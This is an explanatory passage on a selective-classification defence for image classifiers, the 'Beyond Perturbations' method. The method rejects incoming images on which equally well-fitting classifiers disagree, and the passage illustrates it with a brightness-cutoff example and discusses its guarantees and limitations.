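Another approach uses the incoming images themselves to decide what to reject. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and co-authors, 2020) proposes a method that needs labelled known images and a batch of unlabelled incoming ones. An attacker may have chosen the incoming images with full knowledge of the method, and they may differ from the known ones by any amount.

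The method first trains a classifier on the labelled images. It then looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the labelled images but disagrees on many incoming images. It rejects the images they disagree on and repeats the search until no such classifier remains.

For example, suppose a classifier sorts images by brightness alone, and its labelled dark images all have a brightness below 3 and its bright ones above 7. Cut-offs of 4 and 6 both fit the labelled images but classify a new image with a brightness of 5 differently, so the method rejects that image. Every cut-off that fits classifies an image with a brightness of 2 as dark, so the method accepts it.

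Goldwasser and co-authors prove that, with enough data, the method makes few mistakes on the images it accepts and rejects few genuine images from the known distribution. It avoids the need to keep collecting new attacks, because it responds to whatever is in the current batch. However, it has to wait for a batch before answering and repeat the search for each new batch.

The proof assumes that the correct labels follow a rule of the chosen type, and that this type of rule is not too flexible. Large neural networks fit the second assumption poorly, because they can match the labelled images and still give almost any answers elsewhere. A search over all such networks could find disagreement about nearly every incoming image, including genuine ones.

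The guarantee also assumes that each image belongs to one of the known classes. The method accepts a photograph of a tractor if every brightness cut-off that fits the labelled images classifies it as "bright".
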